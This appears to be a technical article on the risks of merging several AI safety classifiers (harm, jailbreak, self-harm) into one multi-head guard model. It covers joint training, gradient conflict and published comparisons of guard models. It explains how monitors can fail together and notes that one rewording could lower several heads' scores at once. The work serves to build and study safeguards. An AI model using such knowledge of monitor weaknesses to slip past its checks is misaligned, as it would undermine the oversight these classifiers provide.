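# Risks of Putting Many Safety Classifiers into One Multi-Head Model

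## How one model makes several safety judgments

A multi-head safety model is a neural network that reads a text once and makes several safety judgments about it, such as whether a request is harmful and whether it is a jailbreak (an attempt to persuade an AI system to break its rules). It is a type of guard model, which classifies prompts (what users write) or replies (what the AI system writes) as safe or unsafe. According to *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026), most commercial language-model products now use guard models to check both prompts and replies. Reading the text takes most of the computation, so an operator who wants four judgments can save a lot of computation by using one model that reads it once. Using a separate model for each judgment takes more computation but may be less likely to fail on every judgment at once.

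### One prompt, four scores

Suppose a user asks a chatbot to play a doctor who ignores all safety rules and, in that role, describe ways of hurting oneself. The chatbot drafts a refusal. Before the draft goes out, a guard model with four heads processes the prompt and the draft together. Each head makes one judgment: prompt harm, reply harm, jailbreak or self-harm.

The encoder, which many papers call the backbone, is the part of the network that processes the text. It splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), passes them through its layers and produces a list of numbers called the representation. HaloGuard 2.0, a guard model for replies, produces 1,024 numbers at each token, and *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) takes 4,096 from the last layer of Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model. This section uses just three invented numbers: 2.0, −1.0 and 0.5. The numbers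 in a representation have no names or fixed meanings, and training determines what they encode.

A head is a small output module that turns the representation into one judgment. All four heads use the same three numbers. The simplest kind of head multiplies each number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Suppose the prompt-harm head has the weights 1.2, 0.3 and −0.2 and the constant 0.3. Its sum is 2.4 − 0.3 − 0.1 + 0.3 = 2.3, which the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−2.3), converts to 0.91. The self-harm head has the weights 0.5, −1.0 and 0.4 and the constant −0.2, so its sum is 2.0 and its score is 0.88.

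A threshold then turns each score into a yes or a no.

| Head | Score | Threshold | Flags the text? | Right answer? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt harm | 0.91 | 0.50 | Yes | Yes |
| Reply harm | 0.06 | 0.50 | No | Yes, the draft is a refusal |
| Jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.60 | No | No |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.30 | Yes | Yes |

The operator needs a combination rule to turn the four answers into one decision. If the rule is to block a prompt whenever any head flags it, the system blocks this prompt, even though the jailbreak head got it wrong.

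A head's margin is the distance between its score and its threshold. The self-harm head has a margin of 0.58 and the prompt-harm head has one of 0.41, so a perturbation (a change to the input or to its representation) has to move the self-harm score further to change that head's answer. Operators choose thresholds to suit the job. The request and reply heads in *Multi2AV-Safety* (2026), a study of systems that generate audio and video, flag anything above 0.5. HaloGuard 2.0 scores a reply token by token as the chatbot writes it, and a single noisy token could stop a harmless answer, so it flags a reply only when one token scores at least 0.975 or two tokens in a row score at least 0.70.

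### Misses, false alarms and F1

A miss is a harmful text that a head lets through, like the jailbreak above, and a false alarm is a harmless text that it flags. Lowering a threshold reduces misses but causes more false alarms, so each count means little without the other. Most papers on guard models report only F1, a single figure that combines the two.

HaloGuard 2.0's weakest result shows how F1 is calculated. The test set holds 1,689 replies, of which 16.7%, or about 282, are harmful. The model caught about 197 of these, missed the other 85, and wrongly flagged about 69 harmless replies. So 197 of its 266 flags were correct, a precision of 74%, and it found 197 of 282 harmful replies, a recall of 70%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which equals twice the catches divided by twice the catches plus all the errors: 394 / (394 + 85 + 69) = 0.719. Papers usually write this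 as 71.9.

F1 weighs a miss and a false alarm equally, which few operators would do for self-harm. It also measures each judgment separately, so two heads can both score 90 whether they miss the same texts or entirely different ones.

### Degrees of sharing

The four judgments in the example could share nearly all of the model or almost none of it. With the most sharing, one output layer produces all four numbers. If that layer only computes weighted sums, it is equivalent to four simple heads, because each output has its own weights. The two designs differ when the output module has inner layers of its own, which the judgments then share. OpenAI's moderation model avoids this sharing by giving each of its eight categories a separate small network. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2023) attribute this choice partly to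 interference between categories.

The next design uses separate heads that are trained jointly. During training, a program measures how wrong each head was on a labelled example and adjusts the weights to shrink the error. In joint training, it adjusts the encoder using the errors of all the heads at once, so every judgment affects the representation. *Multi2AV-Safety* trains its request and reply heads this way, together with the language model beneath them. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes a streaming model that also has one set of heads for prompts and another for replies, and its training adds their errors into a single total. Both sets start from the last layer of the same network, so the report's description of the two pathways as "parallel and independent" is true only of the heads' own layers. The prompt heads learn from the representation at the end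 of the user's message and the reply heads from the one at each token of the answer, so the two sets share an encoder but receive different inputs.

Engineers can also train heads on a frozen encoder, which stays unchanged during training. *Safety Beyond the Interface* does this with Llama 3.1 8B, whose representation feeds small classifiers that return a risk score for each policy. Training one head cannot damage another, because the encoder they share does not change. But a frozen encoder can still carry compromises from its earlier training. In *SafeAtlas-VL*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) first tuned a model to judge images, requests and replies, then froze it and trained light heads for severity and type of harm. Any interference among the three kinds of judgment would have occurred during the initial tuning, and the heads would have inherited its effects.

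Adapters separate the judgments further. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that engineers train for one judgment while leaving the encoder's own weights unchanged. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes adapters built as side networks. They take in the base model's internal numbers, at every layer in the fuller versions, and send nothing back, so the base model runs once however many adapters are attached. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) instead adds a small correction to the weights inside the encoder's layers. In *From Monolithic to Modular*, Flakstad, OneZero-Y and colleagues describe a routing system with LoRA adapters for a request's intent, for personal data and for security threats, and they write that the base model runs once for all three.

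That last claim is hard to reconcile with Krishna and colleagues' point that LoRA changes all of the model's intermediate activations, so the whole model has to run again. They seem to be right, because once an early layer produces different numbers, every later layer receives different input. A single run is enough only if the corrections sit near the end of the network. Monitors that use LoRA throughout share most of their weights, but each computes its own representation, so they save much less computation than the word "adapter" suggests.

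In the design that shares the least, each monitor is a separate model with its own encoder and no trained parameters in common with the others. The HaloGuard family works this way, with HaloGuard 1.0 screening prompts and HaloGuard 2.0 screening replies. But the developers organised both models around the same list of 46 policies, and they took the prompts for the reply guard's main training set from the pool they had built for the prompt guard. The two models could therefore have learned the same mistakes even though they share no parameters.

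Many guard models are language models that write their verdicts as text and have no heads in this sense. *Opir* (Stepanov and Smechov, 2026) describes most current guard models this way, including WildGuard, which covers prompt harm, reply harm and refusal. The generative version of Qwen3Guard writes a safety label, then a category of harm and, for replies, whether the chatbot refused. *IndicGuard* (2026), a guard model for Indian languages, fills in three fields: user safety, response safety and the categories violated.

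A language model that writes its safety labels one after another is among the most tightly shared designs, along with the single output layer, because it uses all the same weights for every label. Unlike parallel heads, it also bases each word on the words before it, so a wrong "safe" in the first field becomes part of the input for the second.

### Which heads can back each other up

Sharing a model matters most when one head is supposed to catch what another misses. Overlapping heads can do this because they should all flag the same harmful input. The prompt-harm, jailbreak and self-harm heads overlap on the prompt about the rule-breaking doctor, so when one head missed it, a flag from another was enough to block it. Specialised heads cover different harms, so only one of them should flag a given input and the others cannot back it up. If a self-harm head misses a message about self-harm,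 for example, a working spam head will not catch it.

Hive's *Text Moderation* documents a commercial text classifier whose heads are mostly specialised. Separate heads classify each message independently for sexual content, hate, violence, spam and other subjects. Some, such as the hate head, grade severity from 0 to 3, while others, such as the spam head, give only 3 for present or 0 for absent. Hive warns customers that a 0 from one head does not mean that the message is clean. The subjects can overlap. Abuse aimed at a particular person may count as bullying "instead of or in addition to" hate, and a threat to beat someone up because of their religion could plausibly trigger both the hate and violence heads. Whether two heads overlap depends on the input as well as the heads, so the same pair may provide redundancy on one message but not on another.

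*Beyond the Prompt* (2026) shows that one classifier can catch attacks that another misses, even when both read the internals of the same model. It studies diffusion language models, which write by filling in masked positions over several rounds. The researchers trained one simple classifier on the model's internal state for the prompt and another on its state for the still unwritten reply. On two sets of harmful requests, the prompt classifier made most of the detections. An attack called DIJA weakens prompt-side detection by mixing mask tokens into the text, but the reply classifier caught many of the cases that the prompt classifier missed. The result covers particular attacks, and none of them seems to have been aimed at both classifiers together.

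### Three combination rules

The benefit of overlap between heads depends on the rule that combines their outputs. The simplest rule blocks content if any head flags it. This lets each head catch what the others miss, but it also means that a false alarm from any head blocks the content. GLiGuard, a small guard model from Fastino Labs, combines its safety and harm-category outputs this way (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, *GLiGuard*, 2026).

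A majority rule blocks only if more than half of the heads flag. It protects against a single head that flags too readily, but it makes sense only when all the heads address roughly the same question. Specialised heads would almost never form a majority. In the running example, only two of the four heads flag the prompt, so the system lets it through. The reply-harm head was right not to flag a refusal, but the rule counted its answer as a vote against blocking.

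Even when models address the same question, taking a majority vote discards information. While labelling their data, Wang and colleagues ran three guard models on the same requests and replies and found that the models frequently disagreed. One model has three possible answers and the others have two each, which makes twelve combinations. Instead of taking a binary majority, the researchers mapped these combinations onto five levels of risk and reserved the top and bottom levels for unanimous verdicts.

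Under the remaining rule, each head triggers its own response. A self-harm flag might show the user a crisis line number, while a jailbreak flag sends the conversation to a reviewer. Hive lets customers decide which classes to act on and at what severity, and Stepanov and Smechov describe Opir's harm categories as a way to route and audit content. This rule loses some of the backup that overlapping heads could provide. If the jailbreak head fails to flag the conversation, as it did above, the user still sees the crisis line number, but no reviewer sees the conversation.

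### What bundling puts at stake

An operator considering putting several judgments on one encoder would first want to know whether joint training makes some heads worse than they would be if trained alone. This loss is usually called interference or negative transfer. An example would be a drop in the self-harm head's F1 after the jailbreak head is added to the training.

A single change can also affect several heads at once. In the worked example, the prompt-harm and self-harm heads both put a positive weight on the first of the three numbers, so a rewording that lowers only that number lowers both scores. Experiments are needed to show whether real attacks can push many heads across their thresholds in this way. Few experiments have used safety classifiers, and much of the relevant evidence comes from image models.

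If two overlapping heads each miss 10 out of 100 harmful prompts, the number that both miss could be anywhere from 0 to 10. A fault in a shared encoder pushes that number towards 10. Engineers call this a shared-cause failure, meaning that several monitors fail for the same reason. Separate encoders remove that cause, but the operator must then run every text through a different encoder for each monitor. How much this improves safety depends on how many other causes of failure the monitors still share.

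## Why training heads together can make some of them worse

When heads are trained together, a change to the encoder that lowers their total error can still raise the error of one of them. Researchers usually call what one head learns to do a "task". Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey on Negative Transfer*, define the harm that remains at the end of training as a task's test error when another task's data is used in training minus its test error without that data. Most research on why this harm occurs concerns tasks other than safety, such as labelling images, translating text or predicting the properties of molecules.

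### One step of training

A head's loss measures how wrong its scores are on a batch of labelled examples. The gradient of that loss is a list of numbers, one per shared parameter, that gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest. If two heads have gradients g1 and g2, plain joint training changes the shared parameters by −η(g1 + g2), where η, the learning rate, is a small positive number.

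For a small step, the change in a head's loss is roughly the dot product of its gradient and the movement (multiply the matching entries and add up the products). The first head's loss therefore changes by about

−η(|g1|² + g1·g2).

The term |g1|², the squared length of g1, is the progress the first head would make by itself. The term g1·g2 is the second head's contribution, which is negative when the two gradients point away from each other. The first head's loss rises when g1·g2 is below −|g1|².

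Suppose the encoder has two parameters, with g1 = (1, 0) and g2 = (−3, 1). Then |g1|² = 1, |g2|² = 10 and g1·g2 = −3. The first loss changes by −η(1 − 3) = 2η, and the second changes by −η(10 − 3) = −7η. The total falls by 5η even though the first loss rises, so a developer who watches only the total will think the step went well.

Suppose the developer now multiplies the second head's loss by a weight w. The first loss changes by −η(1 − 3w), so it falls only if w is below one third. The second loss changes by −η(10w − 3), so it falls only if w is above 0.3. On this step, both heads improve only if w is between 0.30 and 0.33.

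Researchers usually call two gradients conflicting when their dot product is negative, as *CRLoMTL* (2026) does, but this condition is much weaker than the one for harm. With g2 = (−0.5, 1), the gradients conflict, but the first head still improves half as fast as it would alone. If the two gradients have the same length, g1·g2 cannot go below −|g1|², so with two heads a small step harms a head only when the gradients conflict and the other head's gradient is longer. With more heads, g2 becomes the sum of all the other gradients, and several short gradients can add up to a long one.

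Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020) argue in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning* that conflicting gradients do no harm by themselves, but cause serious damage when they also differ in size and the loss curves sharply upwards. Curvature matters because the formula above treats the loss as a straight slope, which is accurate only for very small steps. Where the loss curves sharply upwards, a real step helps the dominant task less than the formula predicts and harms the other task more.

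Later training steps can undo one that hurts a head, so it takes experiments to learn how gradients relate to final accuracy. Zhang and Cheng (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Requirements for Gradient-Based Task Affinity Estimation in Multi-Task Learning*, trained predictors of molecular properties alone and in pairs. Pairs with the most similar gradients gained 2.3% on average from joint training, and pairs with the least similar lost 1.8%. But when they cut the share of molecules two tasks had in common to below 30%, gradient similarity no longer tracked how related the tasks were. This would be a problem for guard models whose jailbreak and self-harm labels come from different datasets, since the two heads' gradients could differ simply because the texts differ.

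### Four causes

The simplest cause is opposed gradients. Suppose a chatbot replies, "I won't explain how to make a pipe bomb." The topic head should output "weapons", but the reply-harm head should output "safe" because the reply is a refusal. If the encoder has one number that tracks weapon words, training the topic head pushes that number up on this text, and training the reply-harm head pushes it down. The conflict can fade if the encoder learns to record refusals in a separate number, which the reply-harm head can subtract from the first. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (Mo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives another safety example. An AI agent that deletes a user's emails without permission breaks the rules for agents, but the text may contain nothing that a rule about harmful content would cover.

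Unequal gradient sizes or data volumes can make a head worse even when the heads disagree only mildly. Developers often fill each training batch by sampling from a pool of datasets. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, point out that a task's share of the batch then acts as its weight. Mo and colleagues pooled nine safety datasets into 32,460 conversations. Aegis 2.0, a general safety dataset, supplies 9,219 of them, and R-Judge, a set of records of AI agents at work, supplies 632. If each dataset trained its own head and batches followed those proportions, the Aegis head would have a weight of 0.28 and the R-Judge head a weight of 0.02. Imbalance is not always harmful. In *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022) trained a network on street scenes,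 and simply adding the losses worked as well as any specialised method even though one task's loss was about ten times another's.

Labels can also contradict each other across datasets. In *Paved with True Intents* (2026), Ferrao, Müller-Hof and colleagues asked people to relabel 1,275 prompts from WildGuardMix, a training set for guard models. The new labels matched the old ones for only 72% of the prompts. The researchers had picked prompts on which their own classifiers were unsure, so the figure would be higher for ordinary prompts. Labels also depend on policy. In *Aegis2.0* (2025), most annotators marked 3,840 examples "Needs Caution", and the developers counted these as safe to train a permissive model. A stricter team could have counted them as unsafe. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) describes annotators splitting almost evenly over some examples,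 including replies that decline to give an answer but show the user how to search for it.

Suppose one head trains on two datasets that give the same prompt opposite labels. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, each "harmful" label pushes the head's score p up in proportion to 1 − p, and each "harmless" label pushes it down in proportion to p. If the two labels are equally common, the pushes cancel at p = 0.5, so with a threshold of 0.5 the head has no margin on that prompt. If the "harmful" label is three times as common, the score settles at 0.75. A better encoder would not help, because both labels belong to the same text. Giving each dataset its own head would let the model keep both definitions, but the encoder would then have to support both.

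The last cause is an encoder with too little capacity. A small guard model might have room to learn slurs in twenty languages or jailbreaks written in code, but not both. *The Bell Boundary of Shared Representations* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) isolated this effect by training toy networks on pairs drawn from four tasks. With three hidden units (the numbers in the shared representation), one task averaged 96% accuracy with one partner and 88% with another. With seven or more units, every task reached 100% with every partner. These accuracies were measured on the training data, but they show that a task's accuracy can depend on which other task shares its encoder, and that this effect disappears as the encoder grows.

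Evidence that tasks compete for the same weights in a compact robot encoder is weaker than it looks. In *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training*, Seo, Jeon and colleagues (2026) tuned one copy of the encoder to predict how pedestrians move and another to plan the robot's route, then compared which parameters had changed most. The overlap rose from 8.35% for the top tenth of parameters in each task to 39.25% for the top half, which they interpreted as growing competition. But random selections of those sizes would overlap by about 5.3% and 33.3% on the same measure, so most of the increase comes from selecting more parameters.

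### When sharing helps, and what freezing prevents

The same formula shows how one head can help another. If g2 were (1, 1), the first loss would fall by 2η, twice as much as it would alone. A prompt-harm head and a jailbreak head could help each other because both need an encoder that can tell a role-play framing from the request inside it. Training on examples labelled for one would then improve the representation for the other.

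Crawshaw's *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) lists better use of limited data and less overfitting among the benefits of training tasks together. Overfitting means learning quirks of the training examples that do not hold elsewhere, and a model is less likely to learn a quirk that helps one head if it hurts the others. In *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* (2026), networks that learned to classify two objects in the same image beat networks trained on one object alone. In a safety example, Ferrao and colleagues got better results from a guard model that learned to state the user's intent before giving its verdict than from one that learned only the verdict.

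If the encoder is frozen, training heads together neither helps nor harms them. Training four heads together gives the same result as training them one at a time, provided the heads share no layers and the training settings are the same.

Freezing the encoder limits accuracy because a head can use only what the representation already contains. Suppose the encoder produces nearly the same representation for a question about killing a Python process and one about killing a python. No head could reliably separate them, however many labelled examples it was trained on. Joint training could change the encoder so that it represents the two questions differently.

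Developers can also block only some of the gradients. *FISHER* (2026), a system that identifies aquatic species in images, keeps its species classifier's gradients from altering certain intermediate features but lets them reach the shared encoder by another route. Tasks can still interfere with each other in the encoder, because it receives gradients from more than one of them.

### Weights, projection and grouping

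The simplest remedy is to weight each head's loss. A developer chooses the weights, trains the model, measures every head on held-out examples and tries again with other weights. Only the ratios between weights matter, so a model with four heads has three ratios to set, and trying five values of each takes 125 training runs. The best results form a Pareto front, a set of models in which no head can improve without another getting worse. Weights let the developer choose a model on that front, for instance one that favours the self-harm head over the spam head.

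Yu and colleagues proposed a method called PCGrad (projecting conflicting gradients), which changes the gradients themselves at every step. It computes each head's gradient separately and checks the dot product of each pair. If the product is zero or positive, it leaves both alone. If it is negative, it removes from each gradient the part that points against the other:

g1 becomes g1 − (g1·g2 / |g2|²) g2, and g2 becomes g2 − (g1·g2 / |g1|²) g1.

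Each correction uses the other task's original gradient. In the earlier example, g1 becomes (1, 0) + 0.3 × (−3, 1) = (0.1, 0.3), and g2 becomes (−3, 1) + 3 × (1, 0) = (0, 1). The encoder moves by −η times their sum, (0.1, 1.3). The first loss now falls by 0.1η and the second by 1.0η, so both heads improve, but the total loss falls by only 1.1η, compared with 5η for the plain step.

Kurin and colleagues proved that PCGrad amounts to changing the task weights at each step. In the example, (0.1, 1.3) is exactly 4 × g1 + 1.3 × g2, so the second head's weight relative to the first is 1.3/4 = 0.325, which falls inside the narrow range found above. PCGrad's advantage is that it finds such a ratio automatically and can change it during training.

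Kurin and colleagues found that training with PCGrad was about 35 times slower than with a plain sum of the losses on a face dataset with 40 tasks, but only 30% slower on street scenes. With three or more heads, PCGrad applies its corrections one at a time in random order. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) notes that this order matters a good deal in practice, and suggests that removing the "conflicting" part of a gradient may therefore not always be right. PCGrad's original convergence theorem covers two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, and even there the method can stall where the gradients point in exactly opposite directions.

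Grouping avoids some conflicts by giving different sets of heads different encoders. Four heads can form 15 sets, and the number roughly doubles with each added head, so training every set soon takes too much compute. Fifty, Amid and colleagues (2021) avoid this in *Efficiently Identifying Task Groupings for Multi-Task Learning* by first training all the tasks together once. During that run, they repeatedly measure how much updating the shared parameters for task A alone would raise or lower task B's loss. They average these effects over the run, choose the groups with the best averages and train a new network for each group.

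On a large collection of indoor images, training a separate network for each group of tasks gave a test loss 10.0% lower than training everything together. Each network was as large as the original single one, so some of that gain may have come from the added parameters. Ayman, Mukhopadhyay and Laszka (2026), in *Ensemble Prediction of Task Affinity for Efficient Multi-Task Learning*, estimate task affinity with less computation by using dot products of gradients already computed during training. They found that these scores miss interactions among larger groups, so they also train some groups in full and use the results to correct the predictions. *Selective Task Group Updates for Multi-Task Optimization* (2025) keeps a single network and updates it for one group at a time.

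Mo and colleagues applied grouping to safety by sorting 15 categories of harm into five domains, such as cybersecurity and physical harm, and training a separate expert model for each. This gave modest gains over the best single models. They chose the domains by how closely the categories were related in meaning, but Fifty and colleagues caution against relying on human ideas of similarity, because these may not match the structure a network learns. It is an open question whether groups chosen by measurement would work better for harm categories.

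### The case for fixed weights

In 2022 two studies challenged the need for PCGrad and similar methods. Xin and colleagues trained models to translate English into French and Chinese, varying the share of French from 10% to 90%, and plotted the trade-off between the two languages. PCGrad and four other specialised methods gave results on the same curve as fixed weights. In most runs, these methods barely changed the weights they were supposed to adapt. Making the model deeper improved both languages at once, and the largest model with fixed weights trained faster than the smallest one with a specialised method.

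Kurin and colleagues went further and kept all the weights equal. They added standard protections against overfitting, such as stopping training early, and found that no specialised method consistently beat the plain sum of the losses on images or simulated robot control. Without those protections, models trained on the plain sum still fit the training data well, which suggests overfitting was a bigger problem than conflict between gradients. Both studies attributed earlier claims of improvement partly to poorly tuned baselines.

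Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, tested the objection on harder problems and found about half of it correct. The table shows the average change in performance compared with a separate model for each task, so a negative figure means joint training reduced performance.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
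| Overlapping digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes, three tasks | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules, 11 properties | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Equal weights did clearly worse, which limits Kurin and colleagues' conclusion to easier problems. Well-chosen fixed weights nearly matched the best specialised method, as Xin and colleagues had argued. However, Gama and Grassi got those weights by running a specialised method and averaging the weights it used, so their result does not show that good weights can be found with little compute. On the molecules, one such set of weights gave results ranging from about −50% to −95% between runs.

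Equal weights often suffice because the specialised methods produce weights near one half when two tasks have similar labels, losses and learning speeds. This might be true of a prompt-harm head and a reply-harm head trained on similar amounts of data, but probably not of a small self-harm head next to a large jailbreak head.

Newer work has mostly tried to find good trade-offs with less computation. *AutoScale* (2025) looks for fixed weights within a single training run, and *Learning Pareto Stationary Fronts via Single-Pass Backpropagation* reports matching or beating gradient-based methods without their extra computation. *The Double Dilemma in Multi-Task Radiology Report Generation* (2026) argues against fixed weights, partly because the gradients of its main and auxiliary tasks conflicted (had a negative dot product) in 53.8% of cases. Such conflicts can slow a head's training without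 making the head worse, so they do not show that good fixed weights would have failed.

None of these comparisons used safety classifiers, and Gama and Grassi tested no language tasks. Their molecule results also show that a better training method can sometimes achieve little, since even the best one left the joint model more than 50% worse, on average, than separate models.

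## What tests on safety classifiers show about joint training

Researchers can test whether joint training harms a safety classifier by training one model to make a single judgment and another to make several, then comparing them on the same texts. A few studies of guard models and hate-speech detectors have done this. Most of the differences they found are under two points, with the jointly trained model sometimes better and sometimes worse. Differences in training data or thresholds could explain part of the larger gaps.

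### Three judgments in WildGuard

*WILDGUARD* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024) describes WildGuard, a 7-billion-parameter language model fine-tuned on 86,759 labelled items to judge prompt harm, reply harm and refusal. It also describes three models trained on the same data, one for each judgment. The table gives F1 scores.

| Judgment | Test | Joint model | Single-judgment model |
|---|---|---|---|
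| Prompt harm | Five public benchmarks | 86.1 | 86.0 |
| Prompt harm | WildGuard's own test set | 88.9 | 89.2 |
| Reply harm | Four public benchmarks | 82.4 | 76.4 |
| Reply harm | WildGuard's own test set | 75.4 | 74.8 |
| Refusal | XSTest | 92.8 | 93.3 |
| Refusal | WildGuard's own test set | 88.6 | 87.3 |

Rao and colleagues write that the joint model did better on everything except refusals on XSTest, a benchmark that tests whether models refuse harmless requests. They do not mention that it also scored 0.3 points lower on prompt harm in their own test set. It scored 1.3 points higher on the jailbreak-style prompts in that set, so it probably scored lower on the plainly worded ones.

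Both losses are too small to mean much. The XSTest comparison uses 449 replies, 178 of them refusals, so half a point amounts to about two mistakes. Removing one source of training data raised the joint model's XSTest score from 92.8 to 94.9, a much bigger change than the loss from joint training.

The six-point gain on reply harm is harder to dismiss, but it may have come from extra data. More than half of the training items are prompts with no reply, and a model that judges only replies presumably cannot learn from them. When the researchers removed 9,491 of these prompts, all written by people, from the joint model's training data, its reply-harm score on the public benchmarks fell to 76.4, the same as the single-judgment model's. Joint training has the benefit of letting a model learn from more text, but an operator who already has plenty of labelled replies would probably gain less from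 it.

Because WildGuard writes its labels as text and has no separate heads, its results may not carry over to heads that work in parallel.

Newer guard models score higher than WildGuard, but comparing finished models shows little about joint training. Stepanov and Smechov compare their Opir models, which judge safety, toxicity, jailbreaks and type of harm, with eight other guard models that differ in size and training data. Some Opir models judge only whether a text is safe, but they use smaller encoders than the multi-task versions, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of joint training. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a "modest" loss of accuracy in its streaming model, which has separate prompt and reply heads, compared with the version that writes labels. Both versions make several judgments, and the streaming one has to judge a reply before it is complete, so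 the loss cannot be attributed to joint training.

### Sexism, toxic language and hate speech

Magnossão de Paula, Rosso and Spina (2023), in *Mitigating Negative Transfer with Task Awareness*, tested a model with separate heads for sexism, toxic language and hate speech, each with its own dataset of online posts and comments. The heads shared a Spanish-language encoder with about 110 million parameters. They compared this model with three single-head models and two "task-aware" designs.

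The first task-aware design adds a phrase such as "Hate Speech detection" to the input text. The second puts extra layers between the encoder and the heads and gives those layers a code for the head in use. The researchers ran every design twice, once with five-fold cross-validation (splitting the data into fifths and testing on each in turn) and once with the datasets' official test sets. The table shows the versions with all three heads. The sexism scores are accuracy and the others are types of F1, all as percentages.

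| Test | Model | Sexism | Toxic language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation | Separate models | 78.9 | 64.0 | 84.6 |
| Cross-validation | Ordinary joint model | 79.9 | 63.4 | 84.2 |
| Cross-validation | Task named in the input | 80.0 | 65.0 | 98.0 |
| Cross-validation | Extra layers | 80.1 | 65.9 | 98.8 |
| Official test sets | Separate models | 79.0 | 62.0 | 76.4 |
| Official test sets | Ordinary joint model | 77.5 | 62.9 | 77.3 |
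| Official test sets | Task named in the input | 79.2 | 62.9 | 78.2 |
| Official test sets | Extra layers | 80.2 | 63.3 | 78.9 |

In cross-validation, ordinary joint training improved detection of sexism but hurt the other two judgments. On the official test sets, all three effects reversed. Each of these differences is also smaller than the margin of error that Magnossão de Paula and colleagues report. The study is therefore weak evidence for their conclusion that joint training "suffered negative transfer on nearly all occasions" in cross-validation.

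Even those margins are probably too narrow. The 1.7-point margin for sexism on the official test set is what sampling error alone would produce with 2,160 Spanish test posts, so it seems to leave out the variation from retraining the same model with a different random seed.

The task-aware designs matched or beat the ordinary joint model in every column, mostly by small amounts. The exception was hate speech, where the score rose from 84 to 98 in cross-validation. No similar gain appeared on the official test set, and a leak between training and test data seems a more likely explanation than a better representation. The researchers also kept the best-scoring settings for each model, and the design with extra layers had one more setting to tune, which gave it more chances at a high score.

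Naming the task in the input means the encoder has to process the text again for every head, because each head needs a different input. This is a drawback for anyone who wants several judgments from one pass. The extra layers avoid the repeated processing because they come after the encoder.

### A small encoder and a larger one

The most informative comparison comes from *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026). Their guard model has one head that classifies a prompt as safe or unsafe and another that marks the words that make it unsafe. They trained it on three datasets with encoders of 86 million and 304 million parameters, using three random seeds each time. For comparison, they also trained the same encoders with only one head. The table shows the prompt head's average F1 when the training and test data come from the same dataset. ToxicChat consists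 of real users' prompts to chatbots.

| Dataset | 86M, alone | 86M, joint | 304M, alone | 304M, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aegis 2.0 | 87.4 | 86.6 | 87.4 | 87.5 |
| WildGuardMix | 87.2 | 86.9 | 87.1 | 87.7 |
| ToxicChat | 76.6 | 68.7 | 74.5 | 78.6 |

Joint training lowered the prompt head's score on all three datasets with the small encoder and raised it on all three with the large one. One would expect this if the two heads were competing for limited capacity. But two encoder sizes are too few to establish a trend, and four of the six differences are below one point.

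Joint training had large effects only on ToxicChat, where a badly placed threshold explains much of the small encoder's drop in performance. Islam and Surdeanu found that the small joint model caught 89.5% of harmful prompts, but only 54.1% of its flags were correct. For every 100 harmful prompts in the data, it also flagged about 76 harmless ones. When they chose a better threshold using separate data, the model's F1 rose to 75 without retraining, so the encoder could still distinguish most harmful prompts from harmless ones. They did not give the single-head model a new threshold, so the size of the remaining gap is unknown.

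The joint models were also trained with extra loss terms that put more weight on mistakes involving words that are usually safe or usually unsafe. These terms do not seem to explain the pattern, because without them the joint model still scored below the single-head model on every dataset with the small encoder and above it with the large one. However, these figures appear to come from a single run.

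Joint training raised the word-marking head's F1 by 5 to 22 points on all three datasets with both encoders. With the small encoder, however, the other head got slightly worse, or much worse on ToxicChat. This is the closest any of these studies comes to showing a tradeoff between heads.

However, joint training improved the prompt head in 11 of 12 comparisons when the researchers trained on one dataset and tested on another. The small model trained on Aegis 2.0 lost 0.8 points on that dataset's test but gained 10.5 on ToxicChat. Learning to mark the unsafe words may have reduced overfitting, which would lower the model's score on familiar prompts and raise it on new ones. An operator would usually welcome that trade-off, because real users' prompts rarely resemble a benchmark.

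The two heads have almost the same task, since the words to mark are the ones that make the prompt unsafe. A jailbreak head and a self-harm head have less in common, so joint training might help them less.

### One encoder, uneven effects

OpenAI's 2023 moderation model has more varied heads. Markov and colleagues claim that its eight separate heads interfere less than a single output module would, but they give no figures. Both designs share the whole encoder, so the claim concerns only the last few layers.

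Another experiment in the same paper shows how unevenly a change to the encoder can affect the heads. The developers had plenty of labelled public text, but it differed from what OpenAI's users wrote. They added a temporary head to tell the two kinds of text apart and trained the encoder to make this difficult, aiming for a representation that would work equally well for both.

They measured the result on real user text with the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and summarises a head's performance over all thresholds. A badly placed threshold therefore cannot explain these changes, although it can explain those on ToxicChat. The table shows averages over three seeds for models trained on public, synthetic and user text.

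| Category | Ordinary training | With the added objective |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.943 | 0.939 |
| Hate | 0.843 | 0.818 |
| Violence | 0.640 | 0.633 |
| Harassment | 0.453 | 0.482 |
| Self-harm | 0.621 | 0.632 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.911 | 0.936 |
| Threatening hate | 0.851 | 0.854 |
| Graphic violence | 0.443 | 0.533 |

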